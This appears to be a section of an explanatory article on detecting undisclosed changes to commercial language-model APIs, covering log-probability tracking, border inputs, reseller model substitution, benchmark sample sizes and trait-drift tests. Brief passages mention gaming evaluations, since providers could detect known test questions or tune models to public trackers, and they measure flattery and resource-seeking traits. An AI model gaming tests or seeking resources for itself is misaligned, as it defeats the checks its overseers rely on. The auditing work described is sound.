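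The obvious remedy is to test every endpoint continuously, which requires a very cheap test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Gao and colleagues' test hourly on one endpoint would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method.

It uses the fact that some services will report the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply, in the form of logarithms. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. Because of rounding, the reported values fluctuate slightly, so the tester repeats the request and averages them. The test statistic is

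S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period, bᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of tokens. If "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.55 and "Hi" from −1.60 to −1.45, S is (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10. A permutation test then shows whether such a difference could be due to the fluctuations. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

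A single letter is enough because almost any change to a model's weights slightly affects its response to every prompt. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, but one in the version of GPT-4o that Microsoft served through Azure.

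At the usual 5 percent threshold, a test that runs every hour would give about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and was also large in absolute terms. A rule this strict must miss some small changes.

The method also misses changes that don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten replies at busy times by making the token that ends a reply more likely, which might not change the response to "x". The main limitation is that most services don't report probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported them.

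*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which doesn't need the probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At temperature zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, and a small change in the weights rarely alters it. On a border input, rounding makes the model alternate between, say, "Hello" and "Hi". A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then produces only one of the two.

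To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 78 percent of 131 endpoints. The tester then sends five of these inputs three times each, at regular intervals, and compares the answers with a stored sample. The method depends on the rounding noise that Thinking Machines showed how to remove. If providers adopted that fix, ties would presumably always break the same way, and testers would have to raise the temperature to see them.

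The two methods can be compared by how well they separate altered models from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Border inputs reached 0.9, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. Gao and colleagues' method came close, at 0.88, only in a version that would cost $67.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match only one with certainty to a public announcement. On 29 January, the provider Together AI had begun sending requests for one of Mistral's older models to a different, newer one. The evidence that this change was intended came from Together AI's change log, not from the test.

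All these tests can detect that outputs differ, but not why, or whether anyone intended the change. A new round of post-training, an edited system prompt, a faulty chip and a harmless software upgrade can all produce the same positive result. At one endpoint in the 2025 study, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text attached to them had changed, probably because of a trivial correction to how the software converts numbers into words. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two didn't answer, and the other two said they could not share details.

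An alarm also doesn't measure tone, so a company could be certain that its model had changed on Tuesday without knowing whether it had become warmer or colder.

### Resellers that substitute another model

Some users get a different model because the provider secretly uses a cheaper one than it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how an outsider could detect this. A dishonest provider can make detection difficult by using the cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the advertised model.

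Resellers offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three of them. In 45.83 percent of identity tests, the result did not match the advertised model, and performance differed from that of the official service by up to 47.21 percent. If someone gets poor replies from "GPT-5" through such a reseller, OpenAI may not be responsible.

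These tests use fingerprints, which are typical patterns in a known model's replies to chosen prompts. A test for change should detect the slightest alteration, but a fingerprint should still match after minor updates so that auditors don't wrongly accuse honest resellers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds fingerprints for 16 models and also tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts. Partial substitution is easy to miss. If a reseller sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, ten test requests will all reach the genuine one about 35 percent of the time.

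### Daily benchmarks and how many tasks they need

Most users care more about whether the assistant can still do their tasks than about whether the probabilities have changed. The direct way to test this is to give it the same tasks every day. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt, recorded ChatGPT's replies to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals, but did not examine why the replies changed. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5 percent.

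A later public tracker, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day on a shortened set of standard benchmarks. Its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, which is little for a company but adds up to $1,825 a year. A benchmark also needs a surprising number of tasks to detect the kind of decline that users complain about.

The required sample size depends on three choices: the smallest change worth detecting, the significance level and the power. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the risk of an alarm when nothing has changed. The power, usually 80 percent, is the chance of detecting the change if it is real. The normal distribution gives multipliers of 1.96 for 5 percent significance and 0.84 for 80 percent power.

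Suppose people compare an old and a new version in a blind test, without ties, and in truth 60 percent prefer the old one. The number of comparisons needed to tell this from a coin toss is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The first term in the numerator accounts for chance variation when people have no preference, and the second accounts for it when they do. The denominator is the square of the difference to be detected, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many comparisons.

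For a benchmark, the tester compares two success rates, p₁ and p₂, and both are subject to luck. The number of tasks for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With a fall from 80 to 77 percent, the brackets contain 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337 and the denominator is 0.0009, so n is about 2,900. The same calculations for other differences give:

| Change to be detected | Number needed |
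|---|---|
| 60% prefer one version | 194 comparisons |
| 55% prefer one version | About 780 comparisons |
| Success falls from 80% to 70% | About 290 tasks per version |
| Success falls from 80% to 77% | About 2,900 tasks per version |
| Success falls from 80% to 79% | About 26,000 tasks per version |

A tracker that ran 100 tasks a day would need about a month of results from before the change and another month from after it to reliably detect a three-point fall. Two of the three faults in Claude's servers in 2025 would have ended by then. BridgeMind's two runs, of six and 30 tasks, were far too small to detect anything but a very large fall.

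A tester can save work by giving both versions the same tasks and looking only at those where the results differ, because the difficulty of the tasks cancels out. Suppose the two versions differ on 10 percent of tasks: the new one fails 6.5 percent that the old one passed, and passes 3.5 percent that the old one failed. About 870 tasks are then enough to detect the net fall of three percentage points. This method works only if the old version is still available or someone kept its results for each task.

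A fixed benchmark, however many tasks it has, can't detect a change in something it doesn't measure, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or in software it bypasses, such as Claude Code. A company that knows which questions a public tracker uses could also, in principle, make sure its model does well on them.

### Measuring a trait instead of any difference

Checking whether a model has become more flattering or less cooperative requires a test of that trait. Researchers usually write questions designed to bring out the trait and have another AI model judge the answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that most such studies leave out the checks any laboratory would make on a new scale.

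The first check is to compare a model with itself. Any difference between two samples from the same model is noise. In a similar check in 2023, Chen and colleagues put the survey questions to each of two versions of GPT-3.5 twice. One version changed 2.8 percent of its answers and the other changed 7 percent. Between the two versions, 27 percent of answers changed, which was clearly more than chance.

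The second check is to measure changes of known size. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and varied the harmful share from none to all. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points in traits such as a model's readiness to seek resources for itself. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from the AI judge, so adding questions improved the test more than a better judge would. The added questions have to be new, because a model that gives a selfish answer to one wording of a question will probably do so for other wordings. Kaplan put each question in six wordings but counted them as one for this reason.

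Averaging over many traits can hide a real change. In a preliminary run with seven traits, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score did not move. Similarly, an assistant could become much more flattering while its average score for good behaviour stayed the same.

Test results can also depend on the model's settings. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. These were small models that Kaplan had altered on purpose, and a commercial update may behave differently. Still, a tester who checks a model only at its default reasoning effort could miss a change that appears when someone turns the effort down.

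It also makes retests of commercial models harder to interpret. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that OpenAI can move to a newer version without notice. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan criticises the study, and other outside comparisons like it, for not stating the smallest difference they could have detected. Repeating the test on a dated snapshot, whose weights are known to stay the same, would have shown how much the results vary when the model has not changed.
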